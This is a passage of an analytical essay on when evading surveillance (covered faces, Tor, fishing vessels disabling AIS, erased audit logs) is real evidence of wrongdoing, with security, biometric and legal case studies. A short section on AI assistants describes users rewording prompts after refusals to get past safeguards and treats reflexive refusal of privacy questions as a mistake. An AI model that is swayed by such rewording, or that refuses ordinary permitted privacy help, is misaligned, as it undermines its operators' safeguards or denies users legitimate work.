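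The two companies were probably counting different things. According to eWEEK, the attacks in Akamai's study tend to be more focused and produce less traffic than those Cloudflare sees. A spam program can send thousands of requests in the time that someone looking for a way into a database sends a few. In *The Trouble with CloudFlare*, the Tor Project suspects instead that Cloudflare labels all traffic from an address as malicious if that address has ever sent spam. Since many people share each exit node, one spammer would then make all of them count as attackers. Prince says that Cloudflare gives each address a threat score and that exit nodes often score very badly, but he doesn't explain how the company calculated the 94%, so the figure is weak evidence of how much Tor traffic is hostile.

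Even if the 94% is correct, it measures the share of requests that are hostile, not the share of people. If 999 people each load ten pages through Tor while one person runs an attack program that sends 160,000 requests, about 94% of the requests are hostile even though 99.9% of the users are harmless. Rami Essaid, the head of a third company, Distil Networks, told eWEEK that 48% of the traffic his company saw from Tor and other proxies broke its rules for legitimate traffic, but that a small number of users can easily produce a large volume of traffic.

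Akamai also found that a request from Tor was just as likely as any other to lead to a legitimate purchase. Tor use therefore does not help a shop predict whether a visitor will buy something, because the likelihood ratio is about 1. Yet it was strong evidence about attacks, so an operator has to specify what it is trying to predict before it can say how informative evasion is.

All these figures are about ten years old, and both attackers' software and Tor's users have changed since. An operator who wants a current likelihood ratio for Tor should calculate it from their own logs.

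### What Tor users visit

A better way to judge Tor's users is to estimate how many use it for harm. People can use Tor to visit ordinary websites or hidden services, which are reachable only through Tor. Much of the network's trade in drugs and child abuse images takes place on hidden services, so *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) used visits to them as a rough measure of harmful use. Its data came from Tor's entry nodes, the relays that users connect to first, which can record where users come from.

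On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of Tor users connected to hidden services. The share was highest in countries that the organisation Freedom House classes as free:

| Political conditions | Share of Tor users connecting to hidden services |
|---|---|
| Free | 7.8% |
| Partly free | 6.7% |
| Not free | 4.8% |

In all three groups, more than nine in ten users used Tor only to visit the ordinary web. The differences between the groups also make sense, because people in heavily censored countries may need Tor to read a foreign newspaper, which means more innocent users for each person looking for illegal goods. In his post *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner names Iran, Russia and China as countries with very many Tor users, the overwhelming majority of whom visit ordinary sites. By this measure, the governments that most want to treat Tor as a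 sign of crime would be wrong most often.

The 6.7% figure is an average over countries and days, so a small country counts as much as a large one. Lindner mentions New Zealand and Liechtenstein as places with few Tor users but unusually high shares visiting hidden services. The share among all Tor users worldwide could therefore be higher or lower than 6.7%.

A visit to a hidden service doesn't prove harm either. Facebook runs one so that people can reach it safely through Tor. Lindner isn't very worried about adults who buy marijuana, though he thinks most traffic to hidden services goes to content that is bad for society. There is evidence for some of that concern. Tampere University reports that an international team examined 176,683 hidden-service domains from 2018 to 2023 and found that one in five of those active in 2023 shared child sexual abuse material. But nobody can work out the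 share of users from that share of sites without knowing how many people visited each site.

The measure also misses harm, because the spammers and password scanners on Cloudflare's list attack ordinary websites. Sonntag studied one busy exit node in *Malicious DNS Traffic in Tor* and found some malicious behaviour, but judged that most traffic leaving Tor for the ordinary internet is probably legal. Research on Tor has not always looked at this larger part of the traffic. In *Mapping Real-World Use of the Onion Router*, Ghazi-Tehrani (2023) criticises earlier scholarship for relying on public lists of hidden services with illegal content. Such lists can show a researcher a good deal about illegal sites but very little about the typical user.

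### Who uses the dark web

A survey in the *Journal of Crime and Justice*, by researchers at Florida Atlantic University and two other American universities, asked 1,750 US adults about themselves. About one in ten had used the dark web, the hidden part of the internet that people reach with tools like Tor. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Some Dark Web Users Share Traits with Those Involved in Crime*, these users differed clearly from the other respondents on every factor examined, including criminal records, self-control, friends who break rules online, and approval of rule-breaking and violence. ScienceBlog's *Dark web attracts people who favor violence over any other crime* reports that, of the criminal attitudes measured, support for violence against other people was the strongest predictor of dark web use.

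This is real evidence that dark web use and criminality are correlated, which implies a likelihood ratio greater than 1. But dark web use is too common to be very useful evidence on its own. An act that one person in ten has performed can't raise the probability of anything by more than a factor of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in 1,000 is planning a serious violent crime. Even if all of them used the dark web, only one dark web user in 100 would be planning such a crime. If the survey's figure of one in ten holds nationally, a rule that treated dark web use as a threat signal would apply to about 25 million Americans.

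The survey also measured attitudes and past records, not what people did on the dark web or why they went there. Someone who approves of violence may have no plan to commit it. The result doesn't carry over to people who turn on a VPN or block cookies, since they may have little in common with people who seek out hidden sites.

### Fishing vessels that stop transmitting

Ships carry a radio device called the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position to avoid collisions. Satellites can pick up the broadcasts, so researchers and governments also use them to find illegal fishing. A captain can switch the device off, which leaves a gap in the ship's track. In *Detecting suspicious activities at sea*, Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) call deliberate disabling a useful risk factor. They add that gaps also occur when too many ships transmit in one place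 or when equipment on the ship or at the receiver is poor.

Those other causes can be far more common. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes most of the missing fishing activity to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage, and only 11 to 16% to deliberate disabling. A coastguard that treated every silent vessel there as an evader would usually be wrong, even before considering why some vessels went silent deliberately.

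Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to isolate the deliberate gaps in more than 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They excluded waters within 50 nautical miles of the shore, where signals interfere with each other, and areas where satellites receive ten or fewer positions per vessel per day. They also ignored gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies. Of the remaining gaps, they kept those that began after a vessel had been transmitting often, reasoning that a device whose signal had been coming through clearly probably hadn't drifted out of range. They tested the method on gaps whose cause was already labelled, and 86% of those it classed as deliberate were in fact deliberate.

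This left 55,368 suspected disabling events, which hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one. The limit that applied to the dark web survey is even tighter here. If 40% of a fleet has disabled a device, knowing that a particular vessel did so can raise the probability that it fishes illegally by a factor of 2.5 at most. Every vessel that switched off its device at some point in three years would make a poor list of suspects. Where and when a vessel switched it off is much more informative.

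To study this, Welch and colleagues trained a statistical model to tell the places where vessels disabled their devices from the places where vessels fished with them on. The model used eight features of each place, including its distance from shore, reported pirate attacks and the amount of chlorophyll in the water, which indicates plankton and so good fishing. The results pointed to several motives:

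| Motive | Legal? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring a catch to a cargo ship unseen | Depends on authorisation | Time that refrigerated cargo ships spent loitering nearby was the most important feature overall, with 49% of the model's total weight |
| Fishing in another country's waters | Not without permission | Disabling peaked at or just outside 200 nautical miles from shore, where most national fishing zones end, and more than 96% of events near such borders were next to a foreign zone |
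| Hiding good grounds from competitors | Yes, if the vessel may switch off its device | Chlorophyll was the most important feature for trawlers, with 50% of the weight |
| Hiding from pirates | Yes, if the vessel may switch off its device | Tuna vessels that use large encircling nets disabled more often near pirate activity off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea |

The percentages measure how much each feature helped the model predict locations, not what share of captains had each motive. A single feature may reflect several motives. A trawler in rich waters could be hiding from a rival or hiding an illegal catch.

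Two of the places where vessels most often disabled their devices show how much the setting matters. Near Argentina's fishing zone, foreign fleets operate on the high seas with little supervision. A vessel called the *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside that zone before the Argentine coastguard caught it and charged it with fishing illegally inside it. Near Alaska, the vessels were American trawlers, which US authorities also track through a separate system that crews can't legally switch off and competitors can't receive. Turning off AIS there hides a trawler from its rivals but not from the government, so Welch and colleagues conclude that the crews are probably protecting good fishing grounds.

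The *Oyang 77* is a persuasive example, but it became one because the coastguard caught it. Another case in the same paper shows why a gap can mislead even when the vessel is doing what an analyst suspects. A fishing crew turned off their vessel's main AIS device but forgot, or didn't bother, to turn off a second one attached to the gear. The second device recorded a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship, and the fishing vessel's government confirmed that the two ships had transferred fish, which both had permission to do.

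Welch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm which of the 55,368 events were illegal, partly because AIS rules vary by region, vessel size and flag. Without knowing which events were illegal, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for illegal fishing. The study is more useful for deciding where to send patrols than for determining what a particular captain was doing.

### When evasion is informative

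The scarf, Tor and fishing vessel examples differ in how many innocent reasons people have for the act, how common the threat is, and what other evidence there is. The next table varies these three factors in the invented example of the wanted passers-by. In each row, a quarter of the wanted people perform the act.

| Situation | Base rate of wanted people | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the person is wanted |
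|---|---|---|---|
| Covered face, mild day | 20 in 100,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
| Covered face, cold day | 20 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.05% |
| An act that only one innocent person in 10,000 performs | 20 in 100,000 | 2,500 | 33% |
| Covered face, mild day, in a place where wanted people gather | 1 in 100 | 25 | 20% |
| Covered face, mild day, plus an independent sign ten times as common among the wanted | 20 in 100,000 | 250 | 5% |

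Acts with few innocent explanations, such as Joh's example of grafting skin onto one's fingertips, are informative in almost any setting. Wearing a scarf in January, using an employer's VPN or using a browser that blocks cookies by default shows very little. As a privacy tool becomes more popular, its use shows less about any one person.

A high base rate can make even a modest signal useful, but the operator has to choose the population honestly. "People near this warehouse at three in the morning" may be a fair group to use if the police know that thieves have targeted the warehouse. A high number of arrests in a neighbourhood doesn't justify using the whole neighbourhood, since that number partly depends on where the police patrol. An operator who has already decided that someone looks suspicious will be tempted to choose the group that makes that person look worse.

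Other evidence helps most when it is independent of the evasion. Multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the last row of the table, is valid only if the second sign is no more common among innocent people who cover their faces than among innocent people who don't, and the same is true among wanted people. A hood isn't independent of a scarf over the face, because people wear both in cold weather. An officer who counts them as separate signs is mostly counting the effect of the weather twice. A shop's report that a woman in a green coat has just stolen a phone is much closer to independent, and it might justify stopping a woman in a green coat whether or not her face is covered.

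Evasion can also remove the evidence that would have cleared someone. Prince compares Tor to a coffee shop that only hackers use. If an ordinary browser connects from that coffee shop, Cloudflare can check the browser's good record on other sites and let the person in. Tor deliberately makes its users' browsers hard to tell apart, so Cloudflare has no such record and has to rely on the address and the content of the request. An innocent Tor user therefore stays under more suspicion than an innocent customer in the coffee shop, although she has done nothing worse. An operator should not count the missing record as further evidence against her.

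### How people react to the rule

Likelihood ratios come from past behaviour, and people change their behaviour when they learn what an operator is looking for. Suppose London police announce that they will question anyone who covers up near a camera. Some wanted people will stop doing it. If the share of wanted people who cover up falls from 25% to 5%, and everyone else carries on as before, the likelihood ratio falls from 25 to 5, and about one in 1,000 people who cover up is wanted.

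Innocent people will also react, and they may react more strongly. A pedestrian who merely dislikes cameras may decide that a scan is less trouble than a conversation with an officer. If the share of innocent people who cover up falls from 1% to 0.1%, about 100 of them will still do so, along with one wanted person. Covering up is then a stronger signal than before, with a likelihood ratio of 50, but it identifies only one of the 20 wanted people. The rule has also deterred about 900 innocent people from avoiding a camera. An operator who looks only at the accuracy of its stops would count this as an improvement.

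Something similar may happen on Tor. Prince concedes that Cloudflare's tests for proving they are human inconvenience Tor users, and that more of its customers had manually blocked Tor addresses than had allowed them. The inconvenience gives casual users, but not spam programs, a reason to go back to an ordinary browser. If those users leave, spam would make up a larger share of the remaining traffic, which would seem to justify the blocking. A chart in Prince's post shows the share of exit nodes listed for comment spam rising steadily over a year. That fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simple increase in spamming.

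Protest can have the opposite effect. If the announcement angers people enough that 10% of them cover their faces with scarves when they pass the camera, wanted people can hide among them, and the chance that a covered person is wanted falls back to 0.05% or less.

Intruders on computer networks can also adapt, either by shifting what an anomaly detector treats as normal or by exploiting the effect of frequent false alarms on the people who answer them. The second method doesn't require touching the software. Axelsson, who expected attacks on detectors to increase as more organisations installed them, repeats old advice that a thief should tackle a burglar alarm while the building is in normal use, because the staff are then used to false alarms and less likely to react if he sets it off.

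Evasion remains a useful sign of wrongdoing for longer when wrongdoers can't easily do without it. A vessel fishing illegally inside Argentina's zone can hardly broadcast its position. Its captain could transmit a false one, but that takes more skill than switching off the transmitter, and a patrol plane or satellite image might expose the deception. A wanted man in London has easier alternatives to a scarf. The software will probably recognise him if he uncovers his face, so he is more likely to put on dusty goggles and a work jacket, or to take a street without a camera. The people still wearing scarves will mostly be cold, unaware of the rule or opposed to it.

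## When evasion defeats a security control

Unlike pulling up a scarf, some forms of evasion get people past barriers, and security staff have good reason to treat those much more seriously. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) describes a government agency that has to keep people out of a hazardous area or a wildlife reserve. To save on patrols, the agency installs cameras and software that detects people. If someone carries an adversarial pattern past a camera, the software reports that nobody is there, and no guard comes. A protester might wear the same pattern on a hoodie, but here it lets someone enter a restricted area undetected.

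### The case for treating evasion as a threat

Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, who worked at the consultancy Accenture, assume that the "user is the adversary" when they analyse attacks. This assumption is practical because an agency that pays out benefits deals with strangers and can't know in advance which of them are honest. Its checks protect nothing unless they also work on dishonest people.

Waiting for proof of harm is also a poor policy when the evasion removes the proof. A thief has to get past the warehouse camera before he can steal anything, so a camera that stops working may be the owner's only warning. If the owner sends someone to check and they find a loose cable, the false alarm has wasted ten minutes.

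The argument is strongest when someone erases a log, disables monitoring or uses another person's identity. People who do these things have usually accepted the rules. An employee agrees to a computer policy when she gets her account, whereas the London pedestrian didn't agree to anything by walking down the street. These acts also have few innocent explanations, so the likelihood ratio is high.

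The control usually protects other people too. A hospital's access log shows who has read a patient's records, so the hospital can clear a nurse who hasn't. An intruder who logs in under that nurse's name leaves her to take the blame.

### From log entries to a risk score

*Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) traces intrusion detection to an early realisation that nobody can fully protect a computer system in practice. Security teams therefore also look for intruders who have already got in. Computers keep logs of logins, opened files, new programs and network connections. Software raises an alert when the log entries differ too much from normal activity or match a known attack. An analyst then decides which alerts to dismiss and which to investigate first.

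Many alerts concern things that honest people also do. In *Ambiguous Techniques*, Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025) call an act ambiguous when a defender cannot determine its intent from what they can observe. For example, an intruder might look up a computer's network settings to find out what network he is on, while a technician might do the same to fix a printer.

Feffer and colleagues' solution is to add context. For a single act, the analyst asks who did it and with what privileges, exactly what they ran, whether the time was normal for them, and which files or machines they touched. The analyst also looks at what happened before and after, and at reports of attacks on similar organisations. If the team knows a particular attacker's habits, it can search for a chain of actions in which each step depends on the one before. If it has only a general idea of what to expect, it looks for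 several ambiguous acts by one user or on one machine, a method they call loose correlation.

A risk score can put loose correlation into numbers. The software gives each sign points and adds them up. If each point doubles the odds, adding points is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. Suppose an intruder is using an employee's account in one of every 10,000 sessions on an office network.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Points |
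|---|---|---|
| Login at an unusual hour | 4 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar device | 8 | 3 |
| Opening files the employee has never used | 4 | 2 |
| Large upload to a new address | 16 | 4 |
| Erased audit log | 1,024 | 10 |

The upload alone raises the odds of an intruder to only about 1 to 625. The first four signs total 11 points, which multiplies the odds by 2,048 and raises them to about 1 to 5. The erased log alone raises the odds to about 1 to 10. These numbers are invented, but the team would find a ratio of about 1,000 for the erased log if the log was erased in one intrusion in ten and one ordinary session in 10,000.

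Signs with a common cause, like the scarf and the hood, inflate the score when they are counted separately. A single business trip can explain an odd login hour, a borrowed laptop and a large upload to a client's server.

Erasing a log also makes the team less certain about what everybody else was doing at the time, which the points don't measure. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), where Feffer and colleagues work, has since added confidence scores to the method, and companies including Microsoft and Lloyds Banking Group tested the scoring. The Center also identified the minimum records a team needs to detect each technique, and erasing a log destroys some of them.

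### Why an anomaly is not an attack

Researchers had published many machine-learning detectors for network intrusions by 2010, but few security teams used them. Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has mostly examples of normal activity, so it works only if those examples cover everything normal. Network traffic is too varied for that, since even within one organisation its volume and the mix of programs can change greatly from hour to hour.

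Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an analyst needs to know. A detector can report that a computer sent far more data than usual, but not whether an intruder was copying the customer database or an employee was backing up her photographs. Policies also differ between organisations, since a university may tolerate file sharing that a bank forbids, so the traffic alone doesn't show whether the backup broke a rule.

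Machine learning has improved a lot since then, and a language model can now read the policy and the employee's calendar alongside the logs, which narrows the gap. But it can't account for a reason that nobody wrote down, and a more sensitive detector will find more unusual activity, which isn't necessarily hostile.

Sommer and Paxson advise designers to give a detector a narrow task and to be clear about the threat it addresses. Log erasure fits this advice better as a target than "unusual behaviour" does, because the team can say in advance why it would be wrong.

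### Stealth and Defense Impairment

MITRE also publishes ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what intruders do. Until 2026, it put hiding from defenders and sabotaging their tools in one category, Defense Evasion. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the April release split this category in two for corporate networks. Stealth now covers concealing actions by "appearing as normal behavior", while Defense Impairment covers trying to break security tools so that defenders "can't see or trust what's happening".

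MITRE's *Defense Impairment* describes the second category as "direct interference with defensive systems", such as clearing logs, disabling monitoring tools and tampering with login checks. Separating this from blending in helps in judging evasion, because disabling an alarm leaves the whole organisation exposed, whereas the alarm still works for everyone else if an intruder merely blends in.

However, someone who does something listed in ATT&CK isn't necessarily an intruder. The catalogue describes what adversaries do, with little information on how often other people do the same things. Defense Impairment also includes changing firewall rules, editing file permissions and making a backup copy of a cloud server, which administrators do as part of their ordinary work. A team needs a record of approved changes to tell intruders from administrators.

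### Fake faces and fingerprints

The international standard for detecting faked biometrics, ISO/IEC 30107, uses the term "presentation attack" for an attempt to interfere with how a biometric system works by presenting something to its sensor. Someone might hold up a printed photograph, wear a silicone mask or cover a finger with a false print.

The definition includes both people who want to avoid recognition and people who want to pass as someone else. Like "attacker" in machine-learning research, the term therefore covers a pedestrian who disguises her face from a street camera as well as the man who allegedly wore wigs to get past ID.me. An operator who uses the term still has to distinguish between such people by the harm they do.

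Testers measure the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine and the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks. They report the first figure separately for each type of fake, so that good results against photographs can't hide poor results against masks.

The standard also recognises that a system may be unable to tell an attack from a genuine user who presents herself badly, for example by turning away from the camera. A software alert is therefore a reason to try again or bring in a member of staff. If the staff member then finds that the person is wearing a mask of another customer's face, that is much stronger evidence of an attack, because it is very unlikely to be accidental.

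### The employee and the website visitor

Suppose a bank employee opens a customer's account and then wipes the audit log. The bank required her to accept logging, and its customers rely on the log to find out who has viewed their accounts. She may have an innocent explanation, such as a full disk or a command typed on the wrong machine. The bank can look for an approved change, check a backup of the log and ask her. If none of this explains the deletion, the bank has good grounds for suspicion even if it never learns why she opened the account.

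Suppose a visitor reads the same bank's page about mortgage rates through Tor. She has withheld her network address, which the bank doesn't need in order to show her the rates. She hasn't changed any of the bank's records, and the bank can still see which pages she requests and ask her to prove her identity if she wants to log in. If the same connection tries thousands of passwords, the bank should block it, as it should block anyone who does that from an ordinary address.

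Whether using Tor defeats a security control depends more on the setting than on the software. If the employee runs Tor on her office computer, she may be hiding traffic that the bank has to inspect to stop customer data from leaving. She would then be bypassing a control that the visitor never encounters.

### How websites treat Tor users

Many websites restrict Tor users before those users have done anything. *Do You See What I See?* (2016), by Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, compared ordinary visits to the home pages of the 1,000 most popular sites with visits through about 900 Tor exit nodes. On average, 3.67% of the sites returned an error or a block page to Tor users but not to others. A separate scan of the internet found at least 1.3 million addresses that refused connections from Tor exit nodes but accepted them from elsewhere.

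A site that shows Tor users its home page may still block them from doing other things. Google displayed its home page to every Tor user but blocked searches from 23 to 40% of exit nodes, depending on the day. Wikipedia let Tor users read articles but not edit them, and Bank of America didn't let them log in. Wikipedia's rule is easier to defend than a complete block, because reading an article can't damage it.

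Some sites blocked Tor deliberately. The hosting company Convio, for example, sent a page with the words "Tor IP not allowed". Other sites used filters that block any address with a bad record. Khattak and colleagues call the result fate-sharing, because everyone using a Tor exit node shares its record.

They looked for fate-sharing by comparing which nodes each site blocked. A site working from a list of Tor addresses should block old and new nodes alike, but a filter that reacts to abuse should mostly block nodes that have been running long enough to be used for it. They found no significant pattern across all the sites combined. But the forum 4chan, which used Cloudflare, mostly blocked older and busier nodes. Neither of the two Cloudflare sites they examined in detail blocked any node less than about 30 days old, so whether an innocent person could open the page might depend on when a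 volunteer had set up the node.

Later studies found more discrimination. *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking* (Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2017) used a crawler that could also search and log in. *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, also checked three other pages on each site.

| Study | What it tested | Discrimination against Tor users |
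|---|---|---|
| Khattak and colleagues | Home pages of the top 1,000 sites | 3.67% |
| Singh and colleagues | Front-page loads on the top 500 sites | 20% |
| Delft thesis | Home pages of the top 1,000 sites | At least 25.8% |
| Delft thesis | The same sites with three more pages each | 31.7% |

The studies measured blocking differently, so their figures don't show that it increased sevenfold. Singh and colleagues show that the simpler crawler used in the first study missed some of the blocking. The Delft thesis found that shopping and banking sites discriminated most. This is roughly what we would expect if operators were worried about fraud, though a shop can guard against stolen cards at the checkout and still let Tor users browse.

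The operators have some reason to worry about abuse. Singh and colleagues examined abuse complaints sent to people who run exit nodes. Of 8,370 complaints that did not concern copyright, 38% were about network abuse, such as flooding a site with traffic, and 26% were about attempts to gain unauthorised access. Yet complaints were rare compared with the number of users. One node carried an estimated 59,000 users on an average day and drew about one complaint every six days. Many victims never complain, so complaint counts are a poor measure of how much abuse there was.

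Most of the attacks involved large volumes of traffic, so Singh and colleagues think operators could detect and stop them without identifying anyone. Blacklists are much cruder. In the study, 88% of Tor relays were on at least one commercial blacklist, and 7% of the blacklists added relays soon after they appeared in Tor's public directory, apparently as a matter of policy rather than in response to abuse.

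*ReporTor* (2026) collected problem reports from users of Tor's browser. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, some sites, such as Airbnb, were deliberately set to block Tor, while others blocked exit nodes whose shared traffic had raised their abuse scores. In 8% of cases, according to another Lantern summary, the page loaded but logging in then failed without explanation. A user who sees only a broken page may not realise that a filter has rejected her, and so may not know to appeal.

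### Getting round an AI assistant's safeguards

Companies that run AI assistants forbid users to defeat their safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits intentionally bypassing its products' restrictions to make the model produce harmful output, unless Anthropic has authorised it. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit circumventing its safeguards and conducting safety testing that it hasn't asked for. Authorisation matters here, as it does with a firewall, because a tester and an intruder may type the same thing.

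Asking an assistant how to encrypt a laptop or use Tor is different, because the user isn't trying to get past the assistant's safeguards. The answer helps her keep her own data private. An assistant that treats the question as a sign of a threat makes the same mistake as a website that blocks every Tor user. If she asks how to encrypt a hospital's files so that the hospital has to pay to get them back, the problem is the extortion she has described.

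Rephrasing a request after a refusal is hard to judge. A novelist may reword a question about poisons because the assistant misunderstood her, while someone else may reword it twenty times to find a version the assistant will answer. Anthropic's wording handles this better than a rule against all circumvention, because it bases the judgment on what the user was trying to obtain.

### Withholding data or defeating a barrier

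These examples suggest that an operator should treat evasion as a security violation when it defeats a barrier that protects other people, but not when someone only withholds data about herself. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what happens when the system doesn't get the reading it expects. If a traveller covers her face at an automated passport gate, she stays outside and the barrier still works, but if she wears a mask of somebody else's face, she may get through.

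The agency's cameras, by contrast, summon a guard only when they detect someone, so a person can enter the hazardous area just by wearing a pattern that prevents detection. She has still defeated a barrier, but only because she went in; wearing the same pattern on the public footpath outside would not defeat one. The agency could make this distinction easier to apply by adding a locked gate, but that would also inconvenience people who have permission to enter.

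A false identity at a bank is a harder case, because a customer's name is clearly data about herself. She can withhold it without defeating the identity check, since the bank can then refuse to open an account and nobody else is worse off. But giving a false name defeats the check, because the account opens anyway. The check protects people whose names fraudsters use, as well as victims whose stolen money might pass through the account.

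That classification doesn't make her a criminal in any wider sense. She may be the person in Joh's example who builds a false identity to escape an abusive spouse. The bank has a legitimate interest in knowing who she is, but her husband doesn't, so the bank could verify her real name and keep her new address off anything he might see. If the bank doesn't offer this, she has still defeated the control, but partly because of the bank's own procedures.

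Number plates let the victim of a hit-and-run trace the driver, but they also let roadside cameras record where innocent people go. A driver who covers her plate only to avoid the cameras still makes herself untraceable to a victim, so doing it on a public road is unacceptable. Covering it in her own garage affects nobody. Benn Jordan's clear sticker is an intermediate case, since a witness could still read the number but a toll camera might not. In each case the cover is good evidence that the driver wanted to avoid something, but that could as easily be a toll or a tracking database as arrest for a robbery.

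Ban evasion shows a weakness in the distinction between withholding information and defeating a security control. Suppose a social network bans a man for threatening a woman, and he opens a second account to contact her again. He has withheld his identity and also defeated a barrier that protected her. Suppose the network also bans someone for mocking its owner, and she opens a second account to carry on. Both people have broken the network's rules, but the second ban protected only the owner's feelings. The network will be tempted to describe both bans as protecting the community, so it should record the reason for each ban, and whom it protects, when it imposes the ban, before anyone evades it.

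The network also has to establish that the second account belongs to the same person. A shared IP address is weak evidence, especially if it belongs to a Tor exit node, a university or a family home. A new account that sends the woman the same threats in the same words is much stronger evidence, and the threats would justify removing it even if the man had never had an account before.

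## What the law protects and what it lets police infer

The London pedestrian breaks no law by pulling up her scarf on an ordinary street, but an officer may still be allowed to treat it as suspicious. Lawful acts can be evidence of crime, and police often stop people because of several things that are each legal. Whether someone may hide and what police may infer from it are therefore separate legal questions, and courts have been much more generous to the person hiding on the first.

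### Anonymity as a right

The US Constitution does not mention anonymity, but the Supreme Court has protected it under the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state demanded the names and addresses of everyone in Alabama who belonged to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The NAACP refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. The justices unanimously sided with the NAACP. Members whose names had come out had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence, so handing over the list would have frightened people out of joining.

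*Talley v. California* (1960) concerned a Los Angeles ban on leaflets that didn't name the people responsible for them. The city said the ban helped it trace fraud and libel. The Court struck down the ban because it covered every leaflet, including those that were neither fraudulent nor libelous.

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. She was in no obvious danger, but the justices observed that people may want anonymity because they fear retaliation, or merely because they want to keep as much of their privacy as possible. Under this reasoning, people don't need a special justification for hiding their names.

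In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court considered the argument that anonymity helps criminals. Jehovah's Witnesses challenged an Ohio village's rule that door-to-door canvassers get a permit in their own name, which was meant partly to deter burglars posing as canvassers. The Court doubted that the permit would stop a burglar, who could register under a false name or knock to ask for directions instead. A rule against anonymity or covering one's face can easily identify honest people and miss criminals.

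All four cases were about speech or association, so a pedestrian who covers her face on the way to the shops would have trouble relying on them. The Court has also allowed compulsory disclosure where it saw a strong enough reason, such as disclosure of the names of people who sign petitions to put a law to a public vote.

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt more directly with AI surveillance, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life as well as expression. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a man who was facing prison for protesting. Police found pictures online and arrested Glukhin in the underground a week later. He said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. In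 *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It accepted that facial recognition can help fight crime, but rejected its use to track down a peaceful protester over a minor offence.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights protected end-to-end encryption, a tool for hiding messages. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it couldn't do so without weakening the encryption for everybody. The court held that a legal duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate because it would expose millions of people who were not suspected of anything.

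Both judgments came after Russia had left the Convention system, so they have probably changed little there, but they guide courts in the 46 remaining countries, including Britain. Neither judgment addresses what the police may infer from someone's choice to use encryption or avoid a camera.

### Refusing to cooperate and running away

In the United States, that question falls mainly under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To stop someone briefly, police need reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts they can state rather than a hunch. The Supreme Court has declined to reduce this standard to a checklist or a percentage. As Joh notes, the Court even lets officers rely on facts that are consistent with innocence as well as guilt.

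In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), two officers in El Paso saw Zackary Brown and another man walking away from each other in an alley, in an area known for drug dealing. They stopped Brown because he looked suspicious and they hadn't seen him there before. A Texas court convicted him for refusing to give his name. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that being in a neighbourhood where people use drugs did not make Brown a suspect, so the officers had no right to stop him and demand his name.

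In *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), police boarded a long-distance bus and asked a passenger, Terrance Bostick, if they could search his luggage. The Court said that a refusal to cooperate, "without more", does not justify detaining someone. It offered this as guidance but did not rule for Bostick, who, according to the police, had agreed to the search.

In 1995, Sam Wardlow was standing on a street in Chicago's Eleventh District, an area notorious for drug sales, when he saw several police cars and fled down an alley. Officer Timothy Nolan caught him, patted him down and found a handgun. Lower courts had disagreed about such cases, as Joh recounts. In 1990 Wisconsin's highest court had called flight "undeniably suspicious", while in 1992 Nebraska's had listed fear of unjust arrest and dislike of authority as legitimate reasons to avoid the police. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme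 Court upheld the stop by five votes to four. The Court said unprovoked flight was "certainly suggestive" of wrongdoing and, together with the high-crime area, was enough for reasonable suspicion.

The majority reconciled this with *Bostick* by saying that someone who refuses to cooperate is going about his business, while someone who flees is doing the opposite. On that reasoning, a pedestrian who covers her face and keeps walking is closer to the bus passenger, but if she sees the officer, covers her face and sprints into an alley, she is closer to Wardlow. Turning around before a checkpoint falls between the two, and Joh reports that lower courts disagree about whether it justifies a stop by itself.

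In Bayesian terms, the Court used the neighbourhood as a base rate and the flight as evidence. It had no figures for either, and the majority conceded that no empirical studies were available and relied on common sense about how people behave. The four dissenting justices agreed that this stop needed more than flight, and pointed out that innocent people may run because they believe contact with the police is dangerous. Such people are likely to be more common in heavily policed areas. The neighbourhood may therefore raise the base rate but also make flight weaker evidence of crime, and the majority counted only the first effect.

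Massachusetts's highest court took the second effect into account in *Commonwealth v. Warren* (2016). It considered figures showing that Boston police stopped black men disproportionately often, and reasoned that a black man who walks or runs away from officers may just want to avoid another such stop, so judges should give his flight less weight. This is a state ruling, but it shows that a court can adjust for innocent evasion without determining why a particular person fled.

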